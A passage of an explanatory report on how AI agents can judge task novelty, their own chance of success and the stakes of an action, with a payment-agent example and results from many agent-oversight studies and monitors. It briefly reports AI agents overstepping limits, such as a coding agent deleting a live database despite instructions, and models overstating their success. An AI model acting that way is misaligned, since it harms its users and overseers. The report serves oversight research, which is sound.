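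The actual system uses a small trained model to predict the two numbers, rather than only counting. The model reads the current task together with a memory, so the same memory can look useful for one task and useless for another. To learn from the result, the system repeats the task with each memory left out in turn, and gives a memory more credit if removing it turns a success into a failure. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash answering, the system averaged 53.4% over five benchmarks, compared with 49.5% for A-Mem, the best alternative. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it averaged 54.6%, against 52.1%.

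Those benchmarks covered exam-style questions and coding problems, which a model can safely repeat. A payment agent can't send the same transfer four times to find out which memory helped, so a company would have to do this in a simulation. The system chooses memories by drawing a random value from each curve, so it sometimes tries little-used ones. For payments, ranking memories by a cautious lower bound would be safer.

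*MemHarness* (Wu, Fu et al., 2026) stores each piece of advice with the situation it came from. Before acting, the model compares that situation with the present one and keeps, rewrites or rejects the advice. For example, advice to pay an invoice once the amounts match might be stored with a past invoice that lists account 4471, which would make it easier to notice that today's invoice lists a different account, 7720.

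The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They then varied what it received during testing:

| What the model received | Success on ALFWorld | Success on WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Advice with its original situation | 85.2% | 75.6% |
| Advice alone | 80.0% | 73.0% |
| No memory | 83.0% | 73.6% |

Giving the model advice without the situation it came from worked worse than giving it no advice, which is a good reason for a task history to keep the details of each case. But comparing the original situation with the current one caught only some mismatches. When the researchers edited ALFWorld situations so that the stored advice no longer applied, the model rejected only 6.4% of the advice, up from 0.6%. It rewrote 56.3% and passed on 37.3% unchanged.

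A rejection could still serve as a warning that the agent's experience doesn't fit the task. During training, attempts with rejected advice succeeded less often than attempts with accepted advice. The warning would need adjusting for each kind of task, since the model rejected 8.7% of memories on ALFWorld and 56.0% on WebShop.

MemHarness also deletes a memory if its Laplace score is below 0.3 after at least three uses. For example, it deletes a memory with no successes in three uses, which scores 0.2. Deleting such memories makes sense for a store of advice, but a task history needs to include failures.

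### Why Mem-π's silence doesn't mean a task is new

*Mem-π* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory model that either writes advice for an agent or abstains. The way the model learns to abstain suggests that it does so for a reason other than having nothing relevant to offer.

During training, the agent attempts each task once without advice and several times with different advice. The software then calculates

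Δ = reward without advice − average reward with advice.

Mem-π learns to abstain when Δ is positive and to write advice when it is negative. Success earns 1 and failure earns 0, with a small penalty for longer advice. Suppose that penalty is 0.02. If the agent succeeds every time, with or without advice, Δ is 1 − 0.98 = 0.02, so Mem-π learns to abstain. If the agent fails without advice but succeeds in three of four attempts with it, Δ is 0 − 0.73 = −0.73, so Mem-π learns to write advice.

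Δ measures whether advice improves the result, not whether the task resembles earlier ones. On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, Mem-π abstained on about 71% of the tasks that the agent found easiest without memory and only about 13% of the hardest. So abstention depends on difficulty, at least on this benchmark. If the payment agent escalated whenever Mem-π abstained, it would send people much of its easiest work. If it escalated whenever Mem-π gave advice, it would flag the monthly reconciliation, which is hard but familiar.

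Mem-π may sometimes abstain from giving advice because its experience doesn't fit the task. In one example, it gave no advice when the closest stored hint would have narrowed a product search too far. The researchers grouped tasks by difficulty, not novelty, so their results don't show how often this happens. The evidence that Mem-π improves an agent's work is stronger, since it raised GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on WebArena from 27.1% to 43.1%.

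### Signs of trouble during the work

An agent may discover that a task is different only after starting it. The bank's software might warn that the account holder's name doesn't match the supplier, or reject the same transfer three times. The history also shows how often such things normally happen. If 41 earlier payments produced no name warning, the chance of one on the next payment is 1/43, or 2.3%, by Laplace's rule, so a warning would be a good reason to stop and check.

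*Sentry* (2026) uses a separate model to check an agent's recent steps for several kinds of trouble, including actions the environment can't carry out, repetition or stalling, and unsupported assumptions. *SciAgentGym* (2026) reports a similar pattern in scientific work, where weaker models often called similar tools repeatedly without reducing their uncertainty.

Repeated failures can also make later failures more likely. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) inserted failed actions and their error messages into an agent's history on ALFWorld without changing the simulated household. One inserted error lowered the success rate by four to five percentage points, and three lowered it by eight to nine. An agent that has failed several times might therefore do better to continue from a clean summary and save the full trajectory elsewhere.

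Agents often fail to act on evidence that a task is going wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. In most of them, the trajectory already contained evidence that should have stopped the work. An agent noticed the problem in about a third of the runs but never fixed it. Because the study covered only failed runs, it can't show how often the same signs appear in successful ones.

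That is a serious gap, because general warning signs have been poor at separating successes from failures at the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that attempted two coding tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A program that scored every attempt by its task's failure rate would reach an AUROC of 0.9 across all 20 attempts, even though it would give successes and failures at the same task identical scores. A monitor can therefore appear to detect failing attempts when it only detects hard tasks.

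In a set of 67,074 coding attempts, the AUROC for predicting which attempts at the same task would fail stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from the second to the twentieth turn, where 0.50 is chance. In another set, from older and weaker models, it rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty. Stopping attempts that were likely to fail saved enough computing to be worthwhile only once AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

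*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that simple features of an agent's first tool result, such as how many words it shared with the question, predicted later failure. The test covered different questions, so some of this predictive power could come from recognising the harder ones. Recognising a hard task helps an agent decide whether the task needs care, but it doesn't show that the current attempt has gone wrong.

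The monitors in these comparisons mostly relied on general features, such as message length, repetition and error words. A specific mismatch, such as a changed account number, could be far more informative. Comparing the current attempt with earlier attempts at the same task might also help. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes a method that estimates an attempt's chance of success from a few past trajectories with known results. For recurring work, a task history could supply those trajectories.

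### Situations the agent has not seen before

Software can sometimes detect a new situation exactly. Tian, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals*, trained an agent called JAMEL to explore web apps. Each step earns a reward r of 1 if it runs any part of the app's code that has not yet run in that session, and 0 otherwise:

r = 1 if C(now) > C(before), else 0.

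C counts the lines, branches, statements and functions that have run so far. The agent earns nothing by returning to a page if that runs only code that has already run, so it needs to remember where it has been.

The researchers trained JAMEL on 86 apps and tested it for 50 steps on each of ten others. It averaged 20.7 steps that ran new code. An agent using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite averaged 19.9 with a full text history and 20.9 when it also had a screenshot, but JAMEL needed far less text per step.

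JAMEL's reward trains an agent to seek out new behaviour in an app, not to judge whether a user's task is new. Opening the standing-orders page for the first time would run new code, but so would opening a harmless help menu. A transfer to a thief's account would run the same code as an ordinary transfer and earn 0. The reward also requires access to the app's code and covers only the current session. A company could save the record of which code had run and compare it across sessions, which would at least show when an agent used part of a program for the first time.

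*Cognitive Agentic AI* (Ghamati, Amirabdollahian and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to recognising new tasks, using a social robot that comments on what people are doing. The robot started with 14 known activities, such as drinking, cleaning and sitting down. One model describes each video frame in words, and another reduces the description to keywords. The software then scores each known activity by how many keywords it shares with the frame and how often those words appeared in earlier examples.

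The robot treats an activity as familiar if it is at least 90% similar to a known one. If the similarity is between 60% and 89%, the robot treats the activity as new but uses its response to the most similar known activity. For instance, it classified "using a tissue" as a new activity similar to cleaning. The researchers left activities below 60% for future work, so the robot had no tested response to the least familiar ones.

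The system detected new tasks with 89% accuracy in recorded videos of everyday activities. In a 30-minute session with a real robot, it chose the right response 80% of the time. The paper doesn't report how many of the detection errors were missed new tasks and how many were false alarms. Choosing the wrong friendly remark does little harm, but a payment agent with the same 89% accuracy could make 110 mistakes in 1,000 payments, and the company would need to know which kind they were.

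### Asking the model

The easiest approach is to ask the model how likely it is to succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tried this on 100 coding tasks. For each task, another agent using the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, or reviewed the finished code and estimated the chance that it was correct. In an adversarial review, the agent had to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The average predictions were:

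| Model | Actual success | Before starting | Ordinary review | Adversarial review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

All three models' predictions were far too high. In ordinary review, Gemini predicted a 77% success rate against an actual 22%, a gap of 55 percentage points. Adversarial review cut the gap to 40 points. The estimates also barely separated good work from bad, with AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58 in ordinary review. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the gaps may now differ.

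Adversarial review, in which the model searches for bugs, lowered GPT's estimates of success by 11 points on tasks that had succeeded and 12 on tasks that had failed, so it didn't help separate the two. Adjusting the original estimates to match past results worked much better. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8, so the review may have revealed real problems for those models. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance.

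Growing doubt during the work wasn't a useful warning either. Claude's confidence fell in 97% of attempts, but it fell about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones. For all three models, estimates made before starting separated successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews did, though again the differences weren't statistically significant. One possible explanation is that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewer.

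These results don't measure how well a model would answer "Is this task new?", but they are a good reason not to rely on its answer. The model may treat what it learned in training as the agent's own experience, and it can't account for records that a search missed. It would be better to ask the model to list the closest past cases and how this task differs from them. Software could then check the cases against the task history and the details against current records.

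If the agent gives a probability, the company should compare it with the actual results. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence could help rank tasks but was too high to use as a probability without adjustment. If payments that the agent rated at 90% succeeded only 60% of the time, the company should treat 90% as 60%. This adjustment won't help much if the model gives nearly every task the same high score.

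Training can make the scores more informative. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded an agent for stating a confidence c close to the final result Y, which was 1 for success and 0 for failure:

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

A stated confidence of 0.8 scores 0.96 if the attempt succeeds and 0.36 if it fails. After training on ALFWorld, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning that success was rare. But the agent also became better at recognising which tasks it would fail, and AUROC at the first step rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70.

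The agent didn't get reliably better at telling good attempts at the same household task from bad ones, although in a text-based game it did get better at telling them apart early in an attempt. The tests used small models in simple simulations that returned every result. A payment agent could learn the same way from its own task history, but only from payments whose outcomes someone had checked.

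## Estimating the stakes of a task

A 2% chance of failure is acceptable if a mistake costs $50 but alarming if it costs $5 million, so an agent needs to estimate what a mistake would cost. It can use rules that people wrote in advance, a model's judgement of the proposed action, or its own history of losses and corrections. Each method misses cases that another would catch.

### What makes a mistake costly

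Besides the size of the loss and whether anyone can undo it, the stakes depend on whom the mistake affects, how soon somebody would notice it, and what later work relies on the result. For the four payment tasks, these parts might look like this:

| | Weekly invoice | Changed account | Summary in a new format | Acquisition payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of loss | $50 of staff time | $2,000 a week | An hour of rework | $5 million |
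| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, the supplier can credit an overpayment | Only if the bank acts before the thief moves the money | Yes, with a second draft | Probably not |
| Whom it affects | The company and a supplier it knows | The company and an unpaid supplier | Its readers | Both companies and their staff |
| When someone would notice | At the monthly reconciliation | When the supplier asks for its money | At first reading | Within a day if the money goes astray, perhaps months later if the seller hadn't met a condition |
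| What depends on it | Very little | Every later payment to that account | Any report that reuses its figures | The whole purchase |

The changed account shows how much the time to notice matters. Suppose the agent saves the thief's account as the supplier's new one. If the supplier doesn't complain for four weeks, the thief receives four payments, or $8,000. If it complains the next morning and the bank can still recall the transfer, the company loses only some staff time. A rough formula for this is:

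possible loss = loss per error × errors before someone notices × share nobody can recover + cost of fixing it

This formula is a suggestion, and a company would need to check it against its own losses. It also ignores who bears the loss. A packaging firm can wait a week for a missing $2,000, but an employee whose wages don't arrive might miss a rent payment. It's better to keep a separate record of who is affected than to guess a dollar value for the harm to them.

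### Fixed rules

A company could hold every transfer above $10,000 and every payment into an account that isn't on file. The first rule would stop the acquisition payment and the second would stop the altered invoice, even if the agent noticed nothing unusual. But the first rule would let through five payments of $9,900, even though they total $49,500. It would also miss actions with no amount attached, such as an email that accepts a supplier's new terms.

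Rules can also cover reversibility. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tool calls into five classes, from R0 for calls that only read to R4 for effects such as sending information to outsiders. A call belongs in R1 only if it meets these conditions:

- The software has a full record of the earlier state.
- The agent can restore that state without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

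R2 allows a small difference that the owner has agreed to accept. Under these conditions, a transfer between two of the company's own accounts could be R1. A payment to a supplier made with the same tool could not, because the supplier would have to agree to send the money back. The rules therefore have to depend on the details of each call as well as the name of the tool.

Many tools come with simpler labels. The Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools, lets a developer mark a tool as read-only or destructive. When Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into their classes, the results differed from their own registry for 118 of 481 tools. Under the converted labels, 20 tools that required approval in the registry would have run without it, and 41 that didn't require approval in the registry would have needed it.

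The registry's ratings aren't reliable enough to check other ratings against, either. Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI system, and ended up with the same rating for only 75 and a higher one for 67. Some of the differences were about whether outsiders might see a change and who could reverse it, which are hard to determine without knowing where the tool will run.

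Restoring an earlier state can also cause damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file erased changes that someone else had made since. If the payment agent restored yesterday's supplier list to undo one bad edit, it would also remove a supplier that an accountant added this morning.

A whole task can contain many calls. *Revisable by Design* (2026) gives each task a reversibility ratio between 0 and 1, which depends on its tools and is known before the work starts. A ratio close to 1 could still hide one transfer that nobody can recall. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, avoid this by scoring a sequence by its weakest step:

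score = min φ(u), taken over every step u needed to undo the work

If a step can fully reverse an action, the action's reversibility score, φ, is w, the rule-writer's confidence in that step (at most 1). If the step only compensates for the action, φ is w × (1 − loss), where loss is the share that stays lost. An action that nobody can undo scores 0. For example, if an agent can cancel an order for a fee, with w at 0.95 and loss at 0.2, the order scores 0.76, and the system blocks it because the threshold is 0.80. If 49 actions in a task score 1 and one scores 0, the minimum is 0, but the average is 0.98, which would hide the action that can't be undone.

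Kang and colleagues tested this on simulated customer-service tasks. It raised the average task score for four of six models on airline bookings, but for only eight of the 18 combinations of model and subject overall. The best model's airline score fell from 0.66 to 0.54. These scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so some of the tasks left uncompleted may have been better left that way. Reversibility is also only one part of the stakes, since a thank-you note to a customer would score 0, the same as a $5 million transfer, though much less is at stake.

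Someone also has to enter the costs. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) describes a system that decides whether an agent should recheck a remembered fact before using it, based partly on the losses at risk. It warns that wrong figures shift the threshold between proceeding and declining without producing an error message. If an accountant enters only $50 as the cost of a misdirected transfer, the agent will skip checks it should make.

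### A model's judgement of the action

A model can detect that an email accepting a supplier's new terms commits the company to three years of higher prices. In several 2026 tests that compared severity ratings, models and people usually agreed on which of two mistakes was worse.

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed models and students four questions at a time and asked which would cause the most harm if someone relied on a wrong answer, and which the least. The researchers combined each group's choices into a ranking. On 1,500 questions, the models' ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with that of 25 students, where 1 would mean an identical order. Agreement rose as the researchers included more judgements from either group, so asking several models would probably give a better estimate than asking one. The test covered only answers to questions, not actions.

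*CAPSafe* (2026) covers physical hazards that robots might cause. People agreed with the models' ordering in 93.3% of 30 pairs. The two hazards in each pair came from different severity levels, which made the comparisons easier than many that an agent would face.

A model can agree with experts about which risks are greater but disagree about how great they are. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) compared five models with human experts on cybersecurity risks and found that the models' ratings followed a similar pattern but were systematically lower. An agent could use such ratings to decide which of today's 50 payments an accountant should look at first. But a fixed rule such as "ask if the rating is above 7" would let too many payments through without review unless the company had adjusted the ratings to match its own staff's.

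A model may also fail to use what it knows. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer on tasks where a fact on one screen made an action on another harmful. Two people judged a sample of the tasks, and 211 of their 212 definite answers matched the benchmark's labels, so the harm was clear to a careful reader. Some models stopped in time, but others caused the harm in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, even though they could name the same risks when asked.

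This is a reason to make the estimate a separate step instead of relying on the agent to think of it. A reminder in the instructions may not be enough. Lei and colleagues told four models to assess the risk of each question before answering. On a score that penalises serious errors more heavily, all four did better than with no extra instruction, but three improved less than they did with a simpler hint about refusing.

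Cursor, a company that makes a coding agent, uses a second model to estimate the stakes. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes a small model that reviews an action before it runs and is stricter when more is at stake. The model can open files first, because it can't tell what a script does from the command that runs it. If it blocks the action, it sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can often find a safer way without interrupting the user.

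The reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. These figures are encouraging for anyone worried about constant approval requests, but they don't measure how many harmful actions the reviewer lets through. Many commands also skip the reviewer because a list of approved commands or a restricted environment already covers them.

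Cursor tested the reviewer on 6,122 labelled examples from about 12 hours of its own developers' work. It added invented cases, such as an agent reading passwords or changing live customer data, because the worst actions were too rare in ordinary sessions. Gomes and McPeak ran each case several times. If the reviewer allowed an action six times and blocked it four, they usually found that its instructions were unclear. A payment company could run the same check cheaply on its own agent.

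### Anthropic's study of nearly a million tool calls

The analysis of 998,481 tool calls that Anthropic published in February 2026 shows what a model's ratings look like across ordinary use. Besides the risk scores described earlier, Claude rated each call's autonomy from 1 to 10. High autonomy meant that the agent seemed to be working independently, and low autonomy that it was following explicit instructions. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores:

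| Activity | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Writing disguised code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Releasing bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

The first row probably consists mostly of security tests. The score for cryptocurrency is surprisingly low, since a bad trade can lose money permanently. The trades may have been small or simulated, though Anthropic couldn't determine whether they were. An average would also hide one huge trade among thousands of tiny ones. Anthropic treats the scores as a way to compare actions, not as precise measurements.

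Claude judged 0.8% of calls irreversible, but this figure depends on the definition of irreversible and on whether one counts calls or tools. Waghmare and Sufi put 115 of 536 tools (21%) in their least reversible class, though agents may rarely use most of them.

About 80% of calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved. The true figures for human involvement are probably lower, because Claude sometimes reported it where there was none. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex.

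Anthropic could follow whole sessions only in Claude Code, its coding agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approvals about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions they did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is the work Claude does between a user's message and its next stop.) Anthropic explains that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Part of the change may come from the product's settings, which require approval by default.

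Watching the agent and interrupting it works well for code, which a programmer can usually test and change back. It would work less well for payments, because an accountant who interrupts a minute after the transfer is too late. The agent's longest turns between stops, those at the 99.9th percentile, also grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, although the typical turn still lasted about 45 seconds.

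Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic lists its most common reasons for stopping:

| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
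| To ask for passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only the last of these is clearly about stakes. The rest mostly concern missing information or preferences, and the study didn't test whether Claude stopped at the right moments, so the increase with complexity is weak evidence that Claude recognises high-stakes tasks.

The study is also limited because it covers one company's models, uses Claude for the scoring, and samples individual calls, which gives more weight to long tasks with many steps. The most serious limit for estimating stakes is that Claude scored each call alone. Reading the supplier list and emailing a customer are each harmless, but an agent that does one after the other could send every supplier's bank details to a stranger.

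Some newer systems track the whole session. *DreamGuard* (2026) scores the risk that has built up over a run as well as the risk of the next action. Waghmare and Sufi's guard moves any outgoing call to R4 once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded runs, including 29 in which they could identify the action that carried out an attack. The guard would have asked for approval before all 29 of these actions, while a rule that only separated reading from writing would have caught 18. The guard added just nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. But all 11 extra catches came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of attack.

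### Finding costly decisions in a long record

An agent can also make a harmful choice during a task that initially looked safe. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests whether models can find such choices. One part uses 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. A model reads the session up to just before the objection and has to identify the decision the user should have been asked about. Two other parts test whether models can find unstated or altered behaviour in code.

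A full match with the reference decision scored 1 and a partial match 0.5. The eight models averaged between 0.26 and 0.51, and they cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions. Longer records were harder. On average, three of the models cited correct evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions and 42% of the longest third, though the longer sessions may also have been more complicated.

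Every session in that test contained a decision worth raising. Sun and colleagues then mixed 50 such sessions with 50 that needed no warning. They gave three models either the plain record or one that grouped each request with the actions and replies that followed:

| Model | Record | Costly decisions flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Plain | 90% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Grouped | 94% | 84% |
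| Kimi K3 | Plain | 50% | 40% |
| Kimi K3 | Grouped | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | Plain | 46% | 36% |
| GLM-5.3 | Grouped | 54% | 16% |

Luna flagged nearly everything when given the plain record, so its warnings carried almost no information. Grouping helped all three models, especially GLM-5.3. This suggests that a task history should link each action to the request behind it. GLM-5.3 still missed almost half the decisions, however. In ordinary work, where such decisions are rarer, false alarms would make up a larger share of the warnings.

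These scores may understate what current models can do, because the researchers ran all eight models with reasoning off or set to low. The benchmark also covers only software. Its reference decisions are ones a user would want to hear about, and many would be easy to reverse.

### What the task history adds

Past decisions can reveal stakes specific to one company. Suppose an accountant has refused three payments to contractors who hadn't signed a tax form. Those refusals give an agent reason to flag a fourth such payment, which a general rule about amounts would miss. Without them, a model wouldn't know the payment was risky, because it wouldn't know that the company once paid a large fine over a missing form. Similarly, a correction telling the agent to phone before paying into a changed account shows that somebody considers those payments risky, even if the company has never lost money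 on one.

Refusals are harder to interpret than losses as evidence of a task's stakes. If an accountant refuses a payment, nobody learns what it would have cost, and the accountant may have refused it only because it was a duplicate. A record of the refusal should therefore include the reason. An approval is even weaker evidence, since the person may have clicked without reading.

Actual costs can be misleading too. The near miss in June cost about $25 (25 minutes at $60 an hour). An agent that averaged past costs would treat a changed bank account as a $25 problem, although the company could have lost $2,000 that day and more in the following weeks. The task record proposed earlier therefore includes the possible loss as well as the actual cost.

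Some systems already turn failures into warnings. For each new task, *MemGuard* (2026) retrieves up to two "failure guards", each of which names a risk and a check to make before acting. The agent sees a summary of the evidence but no figure for the loss. *AIR* (2026) has an agent write a new rule after each incident, and the software blocks any later plan that matches the rule. The June near miss could lead to a rule that stops payments into changed accounts until someone has phoned to confirm the change.

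Records of past work can also make a dangerous action look normal. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) includes cases where an agent behaved unsafely by repeating its own stored actions. The payment agent might once have skipped an approval because the finance director had agreed to the payment by phone. If the record includes the skipped step but not the phone call, the agent could skip the approval again.

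### Why a clean history understates rare losses

Suppose one task in 500 costs $100,000 and the rest cost $10 each. The true average is

(1/500) × $100,000 + (499/500) × $10 ≈ $210.

An agent with a record of 100 tasks has probably never seen the large loss. The chance that none of the 100 contains one is

(499/500)^100 ≈ 0.82.

The average cost in its record depends almost entirely on how many large losses it happens to contain:

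| Large losses in 100 tasks | Chance | Average cost in the record |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | $10 |
| One | 16% | About $1,010 |
| Two or more | 2% | About $2,010 or higher |

The agent can't get the right estimate from a record of 100 tasks. In most cases it would estimate $10 a task, which is 21 times too low. If the record includes one large loss, its estimate would be nearly five times too high. The agent would need about 1,500 tasks, or 29 years of weekly invoices, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one large loss.

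Estimating the size and frequency of a loss separately avoids much of this problem. The agent doesn't need past losses to know that an acquisition payment could lose $5 million, because the amount is in the instruction. It needs history only to estimate the frequency, and it should use a cautious upper limit instead of the observed rate of zero. By the method used earlier for failure rates, 100 tasks without a large loss are still consistent with a rate of up to 3%. If each large loss is $100,000, the average loss could be nearly $3,000 per task. This range is too wide to be a good forecast, but it correctly reflects how little the agent can learn about rare disasters from 100 tasks without one.

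Other organisations' incidents can partly make up for gaps in an agent's own records. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of incidents, attacks and demonstrated weaknesses involving AI agents. In one, from July 2025, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to leave it alone. An agent at a company that has never lost a database could retrieve this case before running a similar command.

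The registry can show what might happen but not how often. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 81 (24%) involved real harm. That share depends on which events people chose to disclose, and it rises to 40% without the ten largest sources. Kumar and colleagues also left financial losses out of their analysis because too few records included them, so an agent would have to estimate the cost of a similar failure from its own company's data.

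Safety work in physical settings already uses incidents this way. *HARNESS* (2025) retrieves past incidents to predict hazards in work plans at high-risk US energy sites. *ICAT* (2026) uses a bank of 350 risks to test whether models can predict physical accidents. Of these risks, 42 came from incident reports and 308 came from safety standards and guidance, which cover dangers that accident reports may under-represent. Similarly, a payment company could add its bank's fraud guidance to the agent's memory, so that the memory would cover redirected invoices even if no thief had ever tried one on the company.

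For a changed bank account, the sources would give very different figures. The company's record suggests $25, the invoice shows $2,000, and fraud guidance might warn that thieves often collect several payments before anyone notices. Averaging these would obscure the risk of losing several payments. An agent would be safer starting from the highest credible figure and lowering it only for a specific reason, such as written confirmation that the bank can recall the transfer until the next morning. Waghmare and Sufi handle reversibility similarly. A call takes the class of its worst effect, an unknown call counts as R4, and anyone who lowers a class for a particular setting must record why.

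## Deciding whether to act, think longer or ask

Once an agent has estimated its chance of success and the cost of a mistake, it can compare the risk of acting alone with the price of asking. Let p be the probability that it gets the task right. It should act alone when

(1 − p) × cost of error < cost of asking.

Rearranging gives the lowest p at which acting alone makes sense:

p > 1 − cost of asking / cost of error.

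Suppose a review takes an accountant five minutes, or $5 at $60 an hour, and always catches the mistake. The agent then needs these probabilities:

| Cost of an error | Act alone if p is above | Errors tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0.90 | 1 in 10 |
| $2,000 | 0.9975 | 1 in 400 |
| $5,000 | 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 |
| $5 million | 0.999999 | 1 in a million |

The agent should pay the packaging firm's ordinary invoice without a review. After 40 correct payments, the chance of failure under Laplace's rule is 1 in 42, so the expected cost of a $50 error is about $1.20. Even at the 95% upper bound of 7.2%, the expected cost is $3.60, which is less than the $5 cost of a review.

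The same record is a much weaker reason to skip review when more money is at risk. At a failure rate of 1 in 42, a $5 review is worth paying for if an error would cost more than $210. At the upper bound of the failure rate, that threshold falls to about $69.

For the changed bank account, the check is a 25-minute phone call costing $25, and an error loses at least $2,000. The agent should skip the call only if its probability of being right is above 98.75%. Its two earlier account changes gave an estimate of 50%. Even the generous estimate of 95.3%, based on all 41 payments, leaves an expected loss of at least $93, so somebody should phone under either estimate.

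For the acquisition payment, even a $5,000 review by lawyers would be worthwhile unless p were above 0.999. No company makes enough acquisitions to show that p is so high, so the agent doesn't need a precise estimate of p to know that it should ask.

### What novelty changes

An agent is less certain about p when a task is new. That alone doesn't change the decision, because the rule uses only the average value of p. An agent that is sure its chance of success is 95% has the same expected loss as one that thinks 90% and 100% are equally likely.

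In practice, though, a new task usually has a lower average too. Laplace's rule starts at 1/2 and rises only as relevant successes accumulate.

Novelty also makes the cost of an error uncertain. This raises the expected loss, because the cost can be far above the most likely figure but can't be far below zero. Suppose an error on a new kind of payment would probably cost $50 but has a 10% chance of costing $5,000. The average cost is $545. With p at 0.95, the expected loss is about $27, so a $5 review is worthwhile. An agent that assumed the most likely cost would calculate a loss of only $2.50 and skip the review.

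The chance of failure and the cost of an error are both uncertain, and the two may be linked. For example, a first foreign payment might be equally likely to work like a domestic one (a 1% failure rate and a $50 error) or to involve an unfamiliar step (20% and $5,000). Calculating the expected loss for each possibility and then averaging gives the correct figure, about $500. Multiplying the average failure rate by the average cost gives only about $265. An agent should use the first method because the features that make a task unfamiliar often make its errors expensive too.

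Asking about a new task can also help with later ones. If an accountant explains how to handle foreign payments and the agent stores the answer, a question that costs $5 might prevent errors on the next 20 payments. The basic rule doesn't count this benefit, so an agent that follows it will ask too rarely about new tasks that will recur.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, developed a method that weighs the expected gain from a question against the effort of answering it. An answer is valuable only if it could change what the agent does. They tested the method on the game 20 Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It matched or beat the best manually tuned alternatives, with a lead of up to 1.36 points of utility when questions carried a high penalty. The agents in these tests had to clarify unclear requests, which is a narrower problem than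 recognising a new task.

### The thresholds models use on their own

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) measured how sure eight language models had to be before acting alone. The models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a person would prefer. Each case came with a hint from a simple statistical model and the hint's accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had received a loan. The language model made a prediction, then chose whether to implement it or escalate to a person.

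DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied the accuracy of the hint, which let them estimate the threshold at which each model escalated half the time. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows how many times worse than asking an error would have to be to make that threshold right.

| Model | Threshold | Error cost ÷ asking cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
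| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

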